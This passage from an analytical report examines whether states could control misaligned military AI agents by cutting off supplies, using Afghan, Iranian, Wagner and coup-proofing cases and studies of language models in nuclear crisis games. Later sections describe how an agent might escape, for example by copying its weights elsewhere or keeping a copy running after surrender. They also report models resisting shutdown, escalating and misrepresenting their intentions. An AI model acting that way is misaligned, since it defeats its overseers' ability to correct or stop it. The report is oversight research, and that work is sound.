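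The February 2020 US agreement with the Taliban required the contractors to leave along with the troops. In March 2021, Janes (2021) reported SIGAR's warning that no Afghan aircraft type would stay effective in combat for "more than a few months" without the contractors. The United States withdrew on-site contract maintenance in May. *After US Withdrawal, Can Afghan Air Force Keep Planes Flying?* (Losey, 2021) reports that the number of contract mechanics, excluding those who worked on Mi-17s, fell from 409 in April to 101 in June.

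Readiness, the share of a fleet available for missions, fell immediately, from 77% in April and May to 39% in June for the Black Hawks and from 93% to 63% for the AC-208s. Sami Sadat, a former Afghan general, later told SIGAR that 60% of the Black Hawks were out of action within months, which fits the June figure.

SIGAR, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Watchdog*, attributed the fall to both the mechanics' departure and a Taliban offensive. Crews were flying every type of aircraft at least 25% past the point when it was due for maintenance. The AC-208 figures are weak evidence of the departure's effect because the Afghans had enough qualified mechanics for that aircraft and only ten usable ones, by the count in Defense Daily's *Demilitarization of 73 Aircraft in Kabul May Have Involved 8 Types*. In a fleet that small, a fall of 30 percentage points is about three aircraft. The Black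 Hawk figures are stronger evidence, since foreigners had done all the maintenance and the fall was steeper. They suggest that a complex helicopter in heavy use has a maintenance buffer of a month or two.

Losey reports that Afghan mechanics took on more of the maintenance work and turned up more regularly. American officials planned to advise them by video call and to fly broken parts abroad for repair. The inspector general, John Sopko, thought the plan could work but would be difficult and very expensive.

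The damage spread beyond the air force. The Taliban were attacking the roads, so many army bases could get supplies only by air. SIGAR found that soldiers in isolated bases ran out of ammunition while depots still held stocks. Former officials said they did not know what was in those depots, because American-funded contractors ran the inventory software and the Afghans lost nearly all access to it when the contractors left. Kabul fell on 15 August, about three months after the withdrawal of maintenance began.

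Air University's *What Happened to the Afghan Air Force* calls the contractors' departure the last straw, because the force was already failing for other reasons. American airstrikes had fallen from more than 7,000 in 2019 to 1,631 in 2020, and Afghan forces had abandoned 200 checkpoints in Kandahar in December 2020, months before the mechanics left. Many soldiers had also trusted the Americans to make sure their government paid them, and they lost heart when the Americans left. A drone fleet without mechanics might lose aircraft as fast as the Afghans lost Black Hawks, but because drones cannot become demoralized, the readiness figures are a better guide to how such a fleet would fare than the collapse of the army.

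### Iran's F-14s

Iran is a closer parallel to a misaligned agent because its aims changed after the United States had delivered the weapons. The United States sold the Shah 79 F-14 fighters, then among the best in the world, with a maintenance package and ten years of spare parts, according to Michigan Public's *Airstrikes may have destroyed Iran's last F-14s, ending a long, strange saga* (2026). The Shah fell in early 1979. The new government did not want the aircraft and discussed selling them back. In November, after students seized the American embassy, President Carter imposed sanctions meant partly to keep F-14 parts out of Iran.

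Iran's F-14 fleet suffered first from the loss of people. American technicians left, as did many Iranian technicians, and the new regime jailed or killed some of those who stayed. When Iraq invaded in September 1980, most of the 77 surviving F-14s could not fly or had no working radar, according to Air & Space's *Persian Cats*. The war made Iran want the aircraft again, so it released an imprisoned pilot and brought purged pilots back as instructors. Within days of the first clashes, about a dozen F-14s were patrolling the border.

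Air & Space reports that Iran at first tried to keep about 60 of the aircraft usable, but had to cut the number to 40 by 1984 and 25 by 1986. An analyst who spoke to Michigan Public put the wartime figure at 20 to 30. The two sources disagree about the cause. The analyst said Iran used up its large stock of parts, while Air & Space rejects that explanation and blames intensive flying and a shortage of qualified mechanics. If Air & Space is right, the Iranian and Afghan fleets had the same weak point.

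Iran found substitutes for most of what it had lost:

- Mechanics stripped some F-14s to keep others flying.
- Brokers and front companies bought parts abroad. In 1985 American investigators arrested eight people over parts stolen from the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk.
- Engineers copied some components and adapted an American ground-launched missile, the Hawk, so that aircraft could fire it.
- Departing American technicians had sabotaged 16 of the F-14's long-range Phoenix missiles, and Iranians repaired them with parts stolen from the US Navy.

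The United States also broke its own arms embargo on Iran. In 1985 and 1986, American officials secretly arranged for Iran to receive more than 2,000 anti-tank missiles and parts for its Hawk anti-aircraft missiles, in the hope of freeing hostages in Lebanon.

Iran suspended use of the Phoenix, its longest-range air-to-air missile, in 1986 because it had run out of the thermal batteries that power the missile in flight. But its F-14s kept flying with other weapons.

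The value of Iran's F-14 fleet also fell less than its size did. Iran used the aircraft sparingly, and one or two could make an Iraqi formation turn back. Outsiders could not tell how many were left. American estimates put the number Iran could fly at one time at 15 or 20, and sometimes below ten, but Iran flew 25 over Tehran on 11 February 1985. A state that cuts off an autonomous agent's supplies may similarly overestimate how well the cut-off has worked.

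The decline slowed once the war ended. The number of usable aircraft fell from 60 in 1980 to 25 in 1986, or about 14% a year. One analyst believes that about ten were still usable when the 2026 conflict began, which would mean a loss of only about 2% a year over 40 years. All these counts are rough, but the difference is too large to be explained by counting errors. Iran was flying less and had had decades to organise its substitutes.

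To keep parts from reaching Iran, the United States gave up a possible reserve of F-14s. When the US Navy retired the aircraft in 2006, the Pentagon had them torn apart instead of storing them. Israel said in March 2026 that it had destroyed several of Iran's F-14s on the ground, though the same analyst thinks some of the targets were wooden decoys. By then, the embargo had lasted more than 46 years without grounding the fleet.

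Iran's fleet outlasted Afghanistan's mainly because Iran had a ten-year stock of parts and mechanics who had trained with the American manufacturers. The Afghans also flew American aircraft but had never done most of the maintenance themselves. A state that wants to be able to ground its agents quickly would do better to copy the Afghan arrangement, issuing parts a few at a time and having its own people do the skilled repairs.

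### Wagner's mutiny

Yevgeny Prigozhin ran the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary company funded by the Russian state. President Putin later said the state had given it 86 billion roubles, about $1 billion, in pay and bonuses between May 2022 and May 2023. Wagner led the assault on the Ukrainian city of Bakhmut. It depended on shells from the Russian defence ministry, whose leaders Prigozhin despised.

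The quarrel over ammunition began months before the mutiny. In February 2023 Wagner complained that shortages were killing hundreds of its men a day, according to London Politica's *Behind the conflict*. In early May Prigozhin announced that he would pull out of Bakhmut. Within days he said the defence ministry had promised him what he needed, and Wagner stayed until it had taken the city. Wagner depended on the army for shells, but it could still threaten to leave because the army needed it in Bakhmut just as much.

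On 10 June the ministry ordered all volunteer formations to sign contracts with it by 1 July. Prigozhin refused the next day, and on 13 June Putin publicly backed the ministry. Pir-Budagyan (2023), in *Prigozhin's Mutiny by the Hour*, records that Prigozhin still hoped for a compromise on 14 June and that on 16 June he tried to deliver papers he said were signed contracts. On the evening of 23 June, eight days before the deadline, he announced that Wagner would punish the military leadership.

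Wagner's men had surrounded the army's southern headquarters in Rostov-on-Don by 5:15 the next morning. That afternoon others were about 360 km from Moscow, and Crisis Group's *Assessing the Wagner Group's Aborted Run on Moscow* (2023) puts their closest approach at under 200 km. Wagner shot down six helicopters and a plane, killing at least 13 people, but met almost no resistance on the ground. At 7:25 that evening, 22 hours after announcing the revolt, Prigozhin said his columns were turning back.

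Wagner already had the supplies it needed for such a short revolt. R.Politik (2023), a newsletter on Russian politics, cites American press reports that intelligence officers had seen Prigozhin stockpiling weapons and ammunition beforehand. According to the Russian Defence Ministry, Wagner later handed over tanks, rocket launchers, about 20,000 small arms and 2,500 tonnes of ammunition, among other arms (Euronews, *Wagner hands over arms, claims Russian Defence Ministry*, 2023). That weight of ammunition would equal about 50,000 heavy artillery rounds at roughly 50 kg each.

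The ministry had an interest in showing that Wagner had never been short of supplies. Even so, the count fits a force that was running low for a siege but had plenty for a day's drive up a motorway. Rationing had limited how long Wagner could fight the Ukrainian army, but not what it could do in one day against its own government. Closing the depots on the evening of 23 June would have been far too late to change that.

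The Russian authorities had warning of Prigozhin's revolt. The head of Russia's National Guard said they knew from leaks that a rebellion would start between 22 and 25 June. Western officials told the Wall Street Journal that the domestic intelligence service had discovered Prigozhin's plan to capture the defence minister and the top general two days before he meant to carry it out, and that he then brought the revolt forward. Despite this, Putin gave no orders for most of the day of the march, according to Ukrainian officials, whose account calls for caution.

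The threat to Wagner's independence probably did more to cause the mutiny than its ammunition shortages. Wagner had put up with shortages for months, complaining and bargaining, but revolted within two weeks of an order that would have ended its existence as a separate force. Prigozhin said his goal was to prevent Wagner's disbanding, and ABC News' *A year ago, Russian mercenary chief Yevgeny Prigozhin challenged the Kremlin* describes the order as apparently the final trigger. The order set a date after which he would be weaker, which gave him a reason to act before then.

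The two pressures are hard to separate completely. The shortages gave Prigozhin a reason to hoard and a grievance that his men shared. His public fury over the shortages may have helped persuade the ministry to bring Wagner under control. Other motives played a part. Prigozhin said he acted because Russian missiles had hit a Wagner camp, which the ministry denied, and Crisis Group wonders whether he believed he had support elsewhere.

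The march ended with a deal that gave Prigozhin's men an amnesty and let them join the army, go home or move to Belarus. Prigozhin went into exile in Belarus and did not get the dismissals he had demanded. British security sources said that Russian intelligence had threatened the families of Wagner's leaders. By 12 July the group had handed over almost all its heavy equipment, more than 2,000 items according to the ministry's figures in the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, July 12, 2023* (2023).

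Prigozhin died in a plane crash on 23 August, two months to the day after he launched the revolt. Many Western officials believe the crash was deliberate, which the Kremlin denies. If they are right, Russia has made the next mutiny harder to settle, because a future rebel has little reason to believe a promise of safety.

### Rationing against coups

Some rulers fear that any part of their army could mutiny as Wagner did, so they keep all of it short of supplies before anyone has disobeyed. They store ammunition in central depots under a trusted guard, count out the rounds they issue for exercises, and give units near the capital little fuel. With such small reserves, an ambitious general lacks the shells and fuel to march on the palace.

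Rationing works best as part of a larger system. James Quinlivan's *Coup-Proofing* (1999) describes how the rulers of Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria protected themselves. They gave sensitive commands to relatives and members of trusted communities, set several security agencies to watch the army and one another, and built a second army separate from the regular one. The second army can be much smaller than the regular one, but it has to be loyal, close to the capital and strong enough to hold off the regular units that could get there quickly. It can be smaller still if those units hold less ammunition.

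Armies organised to prevent coups fight badly. Caitlin Talmadge's *The Dictator's Army* (2015) compares units in North and South Vietnam and in Iran and Iraq. Rulers who feared coups promoted officers for loyalty, restricted realistic training, centralised command and stopped officers from sharing information. Large exercises use a lot of fuel and ammunition, and they also teach commanders to move together, a skill a plotter would need.

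Iraq is the most useful of Talmadge's cases because the same dictator tried both approaches in one war. Iraqi forces fought poorly against Iran for years despite having plenty of equipment. After Iran captured the Faw peninsula in February 1986, Saddam Hussein let parts of the Republican Guard train hard, rehearse large operations and promote on merit. In April 1988 Iraqi forces retook Faw in less than two days. Better intelligence, chemical weapons and Iranian exhaustion also contributed to the victory.

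Shortages can also cause the coups that rationing is supposed to prevent. In March 2012 soldiers in Mali, angry that the government had sent them against rebels without enough weapons and ammunition, mutinied at a camp outside the capital. They broke into the armoury and held the presidential palace by the next morning. Over about the next ten days, the rebels captured the three main towns of the north. The shortage came more from neglect and corruption than from any plan to restrain the army, but soldiers at the front are unlikely to care about the cause.

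Rationing supplies might weaken a machine force less than a human one. Much of the damage Talmadge describes comes from people who never got to practise, whereas engineers can train software in simulation without live ammunition. A drone fleet kept unarmed could therefore be as skilled as an armed one. It would still need time to arm if attacked by surprise, and people to guard the depots.

### How often arms suppliers get their way

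Because single cases can mislead, a few researchers have studied many together. John Sislin's *Arms as Influence* (1994) examined 191 attempts by the United States to influence other governments through arms transfers between 1950 and 1992. Roughly two in five succeeded, meaning that the recipient did what the United States wanted. Sislin looked for explanations in how the United States made the attempt, the recipient's circumstances and America's position at the time.

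That rate can differ from the chance that a given threat will work. Governments avoid making demands they expect to fail, which raises the rate. The count also omits recipients that give way before anyone makes a demand, which lowers it.

*US Military Aid and Recipient State Cooperation* (2011), by Patricia Sullivan, Brock Tessman and Xiaojun Li, compared American military aid with how cooperatively governments behaved towards the United States from 1990 to 2004. With limited exceptions, countries that received more aid cooperated less. Cooperation also tended to lead to less aid later, which undercuts the assurance coercion depends on, that compliance will be rewarded.

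One explanation is that Washington gives the most aid to governments it cannot do without, and those governments know it. For example, the United States stopped arms deliveries to Turkey in February 1975 because of the invasion of Cyprus. In July Turkey took control of American installations on its territory, including posts that monitored the Soviet Union. Congress began easing the embargo that autumn, and Washington lifted it in 1978 while Turkish troops were still in Cyprus. By then Turkey had begun building its own arms industry.

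Pakistan had less to bargain with in 1965. It relied on the United States for most of its modern weapons and was fighting a larger neighbour when Washington suspended supplies to both countries on 8 September. Pakistan accepted a ceasefire two weeks later, though military stalemate and pressure from the United Nations also contributed to that decision. Afterwards it turned to China for arms, so a second American cut-off would have hurt it less.

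These cases involve governments, which can buy elsewhere and offer bases or votes in return. A military agent may have no other supplier, which gives the state more leverage. But if the agent also runs the state's air defences, the state depends on it too, and the agent's position is more like Turkey's than Pakistan's.

### What soldiers have that software lacks

A state that withholds supplies from human soldiers usually has other leverage over them, because it also pays them, can imprison them and knows where their families live. Prigozhin's commanders had to consider all of this on the road to Moscow, and nobody can say how they would have acted if they had stood to lose only ammunition. An AI agent has no wages or relatives, so a state would have fewer ways to put pressure on it. Success rates from human cases therefore probably overstate what control of supplies could achieve by itself.

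Armies also break up as individuals decide to leave. Afghan pilots flew their aircraft to Central Asia, and Iranian technicians left with the Americans. Prigozhin claimed that half the Russian army was ready to join him, but no large unit did. Copies of one AI model in the same situation would tend to make the same choice, so a state could not count on half of a misaligned fleet staying loyal. However, a threat that persuaded one copy might well persuade them all.

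The human forces that withstood a supply cut-off had a lot of help from other people. Iran had smugglers, mechanics and engineers who wanted their country to win a war. A misaligned agent would have to recruit such people in secret. The evidence about denying supplies applies best to autonomous agents, since a Black Hawk needs mechanics whether a person or a program flies it.

Evidence about coercion carries over to software much less well. Most soldiers want to survive, so a threat to leave them without ammunition in front of an enemy frightens them. Software may not value its own survival, in which case a cut-off would influence it only as far as it needed the supplies for some other aim. Software can also run in two places at once. Prigozhin could not both go into exile and stay with his army, but an agent could surrender its drones and accept replacement while leaving a copy of itself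 running on someone else's servers.

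## What model experiments and crisis exercises show

Researchers can test how an AI model responds to a threat by putting it in a simulated crisis. In most of these experiments, a language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) leads or advises one country in a dispute with another. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind in 2024 with invented nations. Most of their models escalated, often suddenly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

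### Threats between models

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in all. Each turn, both sides simultaneously chose one of 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each side also announced what it intended to do, and could lie.

Threats seldom made the other side back down. Payne counted 268 nuclear-level actions, from alerts to actual strikes, and opponents de-escalated after only 25% of them. The figure fell to 18% when the action was at least as severe as using tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons. Opponents that de-escalated only attacked less, and no model ever chose any of the eight options, out of 30, that involved giving something up. The few threats that worked came from a side that had already shown it would follow through. If the same holds for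 supplies, a state that had once imposed a brief cut-off would be more persuasive than one that had only threatened to.

The 25% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often opponents eased off after milder actions. In the game, a side that conceded also had no assurance that its opponent would stop attacking, so the refusal to concede may have come from the rules as much as from the models.

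Deadlines seemed to make GPT-5.2 much more aggressive in Payne's games. Without a deadline, it lost all four matches against other models and usually went no further than nuclear posturing. With a deadline, it won six of eight and typically went as far as threatening an all-out nuclear strike. An agent that knows when its state will replace it also faces a deadline. But the deadline games used different scenarios, so something else in them may have caused part of the change.

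Some games tested the incentive to strike before losing power. In every game about a rising and a declining power, Payne found that models produced arguments for acting before the balance shifted. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the instructions to the rising side included a warning that its opportunity might not come again.

Good behaviour early in a game did not reliably predict later behaviour. Claude did what it had announced in 84% of its low-level moves, but went further than announced in 60–70% of its more serious ones. In one deadline game, GPT-5.2 held back for 18 turns and then chose a large nuclear attack on turn 19. Its opponent had predicted restraint because of its record. Payne leaves open whether GPT-5.2 had planned this.

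### The same model can give different answers

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), League and Dawson of Lawrence Livermore, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, describe a game that at first went much more peacefully. AI models led two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute, setting their own goals and writing their own moves instead of picking from a list. The countries avoided war, even after one received new tactical nuclear weapons. The game turned nuclear when League and Dawson told that country to settle the dispute on its own terms.

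Each version was run only a few times, so the result is preliminary and needs follow-up. It matters for military agents because someone will nearly always have given them an objective.

Another explanation is the text that models learn from. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) points out that the classic works on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and that much less has been written about how to accept defeat. But training text cannot be the whole explanation, because models presumably trained on much the same text can sound belligerent in one game and conciliatory in another. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with people in four crisis scenarios. The models chose much as people did in the first rounds and then diverged, and they justified their choices mainly by the need for stability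 and cooperation.

A model can give different answers to the same question. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked eight models thousands of questions about nuclear policy, five times each. On questions about escalating a crisis, a model gave the same answer all five times in only 43% of cases. The researchers shuffled the order of the options on every run, which may explain some of the disagreement. Three of the models chose nuclear threats or strikes more often when they were also told that the country's survival was at stake and that a nuclear strike was possible.

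The language of a question can affect a model's advice more than the question's content does. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026), nine models advised a nuclear-armed country facing an opponent that could not retaliate. When the two sides were level, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 93% of runs in English and 17% in Japanese. Five other models recommended a launch in most runs in every language.

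Touchent also varied how badly the model's side was doing, which is closer to the position of an agent facing a cut-off. In English, Claude Opus 4.6 never launched when its side was level or ahead, but launched in 90% of runs when nothing else could prevent defeat. Claude Haiku 4.5 launched less often when losing (10% of runs) than when level (33%), though with only 30 runs of each this difference could be chance. A threat that leaves an agent no other way to reach its aim might therefore provoke some models into the action it was meant to prevent.

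A state would learn very little from threatening its agent once in a test and seeing it obey. It would need to repeat the test many times, with different wording, and again after each update. Newer models have already replaced the ones in Payne's study.

### An experiment on supplies

None of the studies by Payne, Touchent, Jensen and colleagues, or League and Dawson varied how much a model depended on supplies and measured whether it obeyed. In other tests, some models have acted to avoid being shut down or replaced, which *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) treats as a legitimate near-term concern. Those tests do not show whether controlling the models' supplies would have changed their behavior.

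A simple experiment could test this. Suppose a model runs a simulated drone fleet and earns one point for each of the next ten turns in which the fleet can fly. Its commander then orders it to abandon a side job worth three points. Continued supply is worth ten points to the model if the fleet has no reserves, but only two if it has reserves for eight turns.

The experimenters would also vary how believable the threat was. In earlier rounds, the model would see disobedient fleets lose their supplies either nine times in ten or one time in ten. Obedient fleets would keep theirs nine times in ten. The earlier formula for coercion, (q + c − 1)V > W, then predicts what a model that cared only about points would do:

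| | Cut-off likely (90%) | Cut-off unlikely (10%) |
|---|---|---|
| **No reserves** | Obeys (8 is more than 3) | Disobeys (0 is less than 3) |
| **Reserves for eight turns** | Disobeys (1.6 is less than 3) | Disobeys (0 is less than 3) |

The results would show that controlling a model's supplies gave the state leverage only if the model obeyed more often when it had no reserves and expected a cut-off. If it obeyed in all four cases, there would be some other reason, perhaps that its makers had trained it to follow orders, and a model that disobeyed in all four would be unaffected by the threat.

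The experimenters could then let obedient fleets keep their supplies only three times in ten and see whether obedience falls as the formula predicts. They could also record whether the model builds up reserves before the order comes and whether it reports them honestly.

Reliably distinguishing an obedience rate of 70% from one of 50% takes about 90 runs of each case, or fewer than 400 in all. League and Dawson estimate that a similar experiment on the causes of escalation would take a few hundred runs of one model. Much larger experiments are also practical. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) covers eight models in six roles in a dispute over Greenland, with at least 1,613 observations for each combination of model and role.

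The experiment should use an invented setting, because models sometimes repeat history instead of responding to the situation. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic wargames, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever else had happened. Even with an invented setting, the results might not hold outside a game. Several models Touchent tested refused to answer direct questions about nuclear strikes but took part when the same decision was a move in a board game. A model might likewise disobey a simulated commander and obey a real one, or the reverse.

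### Officials who did not know who was attacking

Control of supplies is useful only if officials decide to use it in time. In 2025 the American research organisation RAND ran four two-hour exercises to explore how they might decide. Participants played senior members of the National Security Council advising the president (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, *Infinite Potential*, 2025). Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts. Only the last group consisted entirely of officials.

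The "Robot Insurgency" exercise had two turns. In the first, a huge cyberattack had hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. In the second, set a week later, participants learnt that the attackers were AI agents outside anyone's control. The agents had spread around the world and were taking over factories, for unknown reasons.

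In the first turn, participants' preferred response depended on whom they suspected. If China was responsible, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, for example around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China at once to lock down networks. These responses were hard to reconcile because the United States could hardly prepare to fight China while asking for its help.

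Participants found some steps that made sense whoever the attacker was, including protecting critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and drones. A state could take these steps before identifying the attacker, which would shorten the delay before a cut-off.

However, they doubted that the government could carry out a large shutdown. They did not know which systems were most at risk or how to turn off only those. They would have needed help from the companies, some of them foreign, that made and ran the machines. One group pointed out that the AI had probably compromised ordinary communications too, so officials would need another way to coordinate the response.

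These are the participants' opinions about a script, so they are evidence of what officials would want to know, but they don't test whether a cut-off would work. The designers also chose to put a week between the attack and its explanation. But if identifying a real attacker took that long, an agent that needed four days to reach its aim would already have done so.

A state might be just as unsure about its own weapons. A drone that attacks the wrong target may be misaligned, faulty or under an enemy's control. If an enemy has hijacked a few drones to make the state ground the rest, a general cut-off would achieve the enemy's aim. Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit-breakers for accidents and gradually tougher measures against an AI that resists, but officials would still have to work out whether they were facing an accident or a resisting AI.

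*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes later exercises that used the same method with more officials. They were held in Germany, the Netherlands and France, with 15 to 20 senior officials in each.

### Cutting off an AI that has already spread

Some participants in RAND's exercise suggested using electromagnetic pulse weapons against the rogue AI. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, November 2025), also from RAND, examines that idea and two others. It assumes that an AI has spread around the world, or soon will, and threatens a catastrophe. It considers only measures that the United States might take quickly, by itself and with worldwide effect.

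The first is to explode nuclear warheads high above the Earth. Each would produce an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that creates damaging voltages in wires and circuits. A strong pulse covers only about 100,000 square kilometres, so it would take 50 to 100 explosions to cover the mainland United States and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. Many computers might still survive, because a metal-sided building without windows weakens the pulse tenfold. The power grid, which people also need, would probably suffer badly. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear war and retaliate.

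Shutting down the internet would be less violent but harder to complete. Vermeer considers three ways to do it:

- **Withdrawing routes.** The largest networks tell other networks where to send data. If they all stopped at once, most of the internet would become unreachable, but many of them are outside the United States.
- **Disabling the address book.** Thirteen root servers underpin the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. Nine of their 12 operators have headquarters in the United States. Stored copies would keep most lookups working for about a day, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly.
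- **Disconnecting cables.** Closing the 10 to 20 busiest exchange points and important groups of undersea cables would probably disrupt most traffic. But there are more than 1,000 exchange points and 600 active or planned cables, as well as satellites and private links.

All three would harm banking, emergency services and the control of power and water systems. They would slow the AI's spread but would not remove it from computers it had already reached, and people would then have to search for it without the internet.

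Vermeer's third option is to release other software against the AI. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves from machine to machine and use up the computing power the AI needs. "Hunter/killer AI" would find and delete copies of the rogue AI. Vermeer thinks these tools are more likely to work than the other two options, and they would do less direct damage. But nobody has shown that they could beat a capable AI, and people might lose control of them too. An off-switch would make them safer, but the rogue AI might find and use it.

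The pulse and the internet shutdown cause so much damage because they cut off everyone to reach the AI. Vermeer suggests that officials who know where the AI is might instead cut power to a cluster of data centres or to a region.

### An agent on known military sites

A planning agent that runs only at military sites is much easier to isolate. The state knows where the computers are, controls access to them, and can send people to disconnect the network and switch off the power. It does not need help from foreign companies and can leave civilian networks running.

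An agent is much harder to stop when it has many copies. Suppose that any surviving copy could continue the agent's plan, and that the state has a 95% chance of stopping each copy in time, independently of the others. If there are three copies at separate sites, the state has an 86% chance of stopping them all. If there are 100, its chance is about 0.6%.

Military sites can also be harder to cut off from outside because they may have their own generators, armed guards and communications separate from the public internet. The US military has a standard for shielding its command centres against electromagnetic pulses, so a pulse might black out the surrounding cities while the agent kept running. The state's advantage therefore depends on having people inside the site who will carry out the order to cut the agent off.

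The state also has to act before the agent copies itself elsewhere. A compressed model with a trillion parameters takes up about 500 gigabytes. An agent running on such a model could send out a full copy of itself in a little over an hour over a one-gigabit connection, which many offices have. At 50 kilobits per second, the speed DARPA's drone-swarm developers had to work with, the same copy would take about two and a half years. A slow outgoing connection would still be fast enough for the agent's written orders, so a state could limit the agent's ability to escape without making the agent useless.

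## How automation and stockpiles reduce the need for human suppliers

An agent with a larger stockpile can run longer after its suppliers cut it off. In the earlier inequality, D + B < G, this raises B, which a state can offset by noticing trouble sooner. Automation moves people's work to machines, until nobody is left who could refuse to do it. If machines can replace every input before the old supply runs out, the agent never stops, however early the state acts.

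Militaries are doing both, mostly to survive jamming and attacks on their supply lines. Progress is much faster for some inputs than for others.

### Communications

A fibre-optic drone trails a thin glass cable back to its pilot, so there is no radio signal to jam. In September, Vivdych (2026) reported in *20% to 70%* that these drones had grown from about 20% to 70% of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses.

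Drones controlled through fibre-optic cable usually have a human operator at the other end, perhaps 20 km away, who can unplug the cable. This limits the risk for a state worried about misaligned agents. The danger would come if a planning agent sent the commands instead, because nobody could jam the signal, and soldiers would have to find and cut each cable or reach the equipment at its end.

Fibre also replaces one supplier with another. China has more than 60% of the world's capacity to make optical fibre, according to *俄烏戰爭光纖無人機發展受矚 俄中合作增威脅【獨家】* (2026) from CNA, Taiwan's national news agency. Russia and Ukraine are competing to buy this fibre. Politika's *Русија и Украјина у трци за кинеским оптичким влакнима* (2026) reports that a kilometre of good fibre cost about $4 in the spring and almost $30 by November. At those prices, the cable for a drone with a 20 km range went from about $80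 to almost $600.

Drone makers may want 146 million km of fibre by the end of 2026, 155% more than a year earlier. Nikolaev (2026) relays this Financial Times forecast in *Стало известно, что осложнит выпуск дронов на Украине*, on a Russian state news site. Tom's Hardware's *AI data center buildout triggers massive fiber optic cable shortage* attributes the shortage to data centre construction and reports that Russia has secured 37 million miles (60 million km) of cable. Ukrainian units that turned to fibre to escape jamming now depend on Chinese factories and have to outbid AI companies.

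Onboard guidance reduces a drone's need for a communications link, though so far only for short periods. In July 2025 the company Auterion announced that it would send Ukraine 33,000 guidance kits under a Pentagon contract. The pilot picks a target, and the kit can steer the drone to it from about a kilometre away even if jamming cuts the connection. At 100 km/h, that last kilometre takes 36 seconds, and the drone needs its pilot for the rest of the flight.

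### Munitions

Western governments are rebuilding stocks of missiles that recent wars have run down. In January 2026, Lockheed Martin agreed with the Pentagon to raise output of its PAC-3 interceptor, which Patriot batteries fire at incoming missiles, from about 600 a year to 2,000 a year over seven years. The higher rate is about 38 a week, enough to fire at 19 incoming missiles if a battery uses two on each. In a heavy attack, an agent running air defences would depend on its stockpile, and new production would come too slowly to replace a supply that the state had cut off.

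A stockpile lets an agent operate longer without resupply only if the agent can access it. Guards can withhold missiles stored in a depot, but they lose that control once the missiles are in launchers. In June 2025 Ukraine attacked Russian air bases with 117 small drones hidden in wooden cabins on lorries. It had the lorries driven close to the bases and opened the cabin roofs by remote control. People had spent 18 months preparing the attack and they piloted the drones, but nobody had to load or deliver anything on the day. If an agent had been in command, withholding supplies that morning would not have stopped the attack.

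Small drones suit this kind of storage because they are cheap and carry their own warheads. Nikolaev reports that, according to the European Union's defence commissioner, the EU plans to supply Ukraine with up to 20 million drones in 2027, or about 55,000 a day. An army receiving drones at that rate could easily hold months' worth in forward stores, unless it chose to keep the stores small.

Production is also moving closer to the front. Many Ukrainian drone units have workshops where soldiers assemble and repair drones, print plastic parts and fit explosives. This shortens delivery and lets a unit change its designs within days, but the motors, cameras and chips still come from distant factories, many of them Chinese. Explosives are even harder to make locally. No American factory has made TNT since 1986, and a replacement in Kentucky is not due until 2028. A front-line workshop is therefore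 another kind of stockpile, because it can run only as long as its parts last.

### Delivery

Delivery has changed faster than anything else on the list. Trucks must stop some way behind the front because drones attack anything that moves closer. Soldiers used to carry supplies the rest of the way by pickup, then by motorcycle or all-terrain vehicle, and finally on their backs. Ground robots, small uncrewed vehicles on wheels or tracks, now do much of this work.

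Ukraine's defence ministry counted 7,511 supply and evacuation missions by ground robots in January 2026 and 31,398 in October, or about 1,000 a day, according to Ukrinform's *НРК уперше виконали понад 30 тисяч логістичних та евакуаційних місій за місяць* (2026). Monthly growth slowed from 26% in August to 10% in October, but the total has risen every month this year.

Bidochko (2026), in *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival*, reports that robots in the 3rd Assault Brigade delivered 30 tons of supplies in January 2025 and were delivering 300 tons a month a year later. Combat accounts for only about 2% of what the brigade's ground robots do. In the 21st Unmanned Systems Regiment, robots handle up to 90% of deliveries. Heavy flying drones bring almost all the food, water and ammunition to some of the most exposed positions.

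Most of these robots are steered by a human who watches video from somewhere safer, but a few have begun to drive themselves. Mukhina (2026), in *Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map*, describes a National Guard robot that covered almost 20 km with nobody steering. Soldiers had done part of the navigation in advance by scanning the route, and the crew spent the journey watching for mines and Russian drones. The manufacturer Tencore says its software drove robots along a front-line route for 17 hours, which it calls a world first. Katola (2026), in *AI drives Ukrainian ground robots on 17-hour front-line route*, notes that three weeks earlier the company had said only that its first combat mission was "maybe" the world's first. Both accounts come from people with a reason to advertise the robots.

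Robots also break, and enemies destroy them. Bidochko describes a soldier trapped near Russian positions for 33 days. Ukraine lost six robots trying to reach him before the seventh brought him back. Ukraine says it hit more than 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026, and that these losses are forcing Russia to use troops and armoured vehicles for supply runs again. However, *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026* (Vivdych, 2026) gives the Ukrainian General Staff's own tally as only 3,213 since 2022. The two counts may include different things, but the larger one still warrants caution. If Russia has gone back to using soldiers, an army that automates its supply runs can need human suppliers again when its robots run out.

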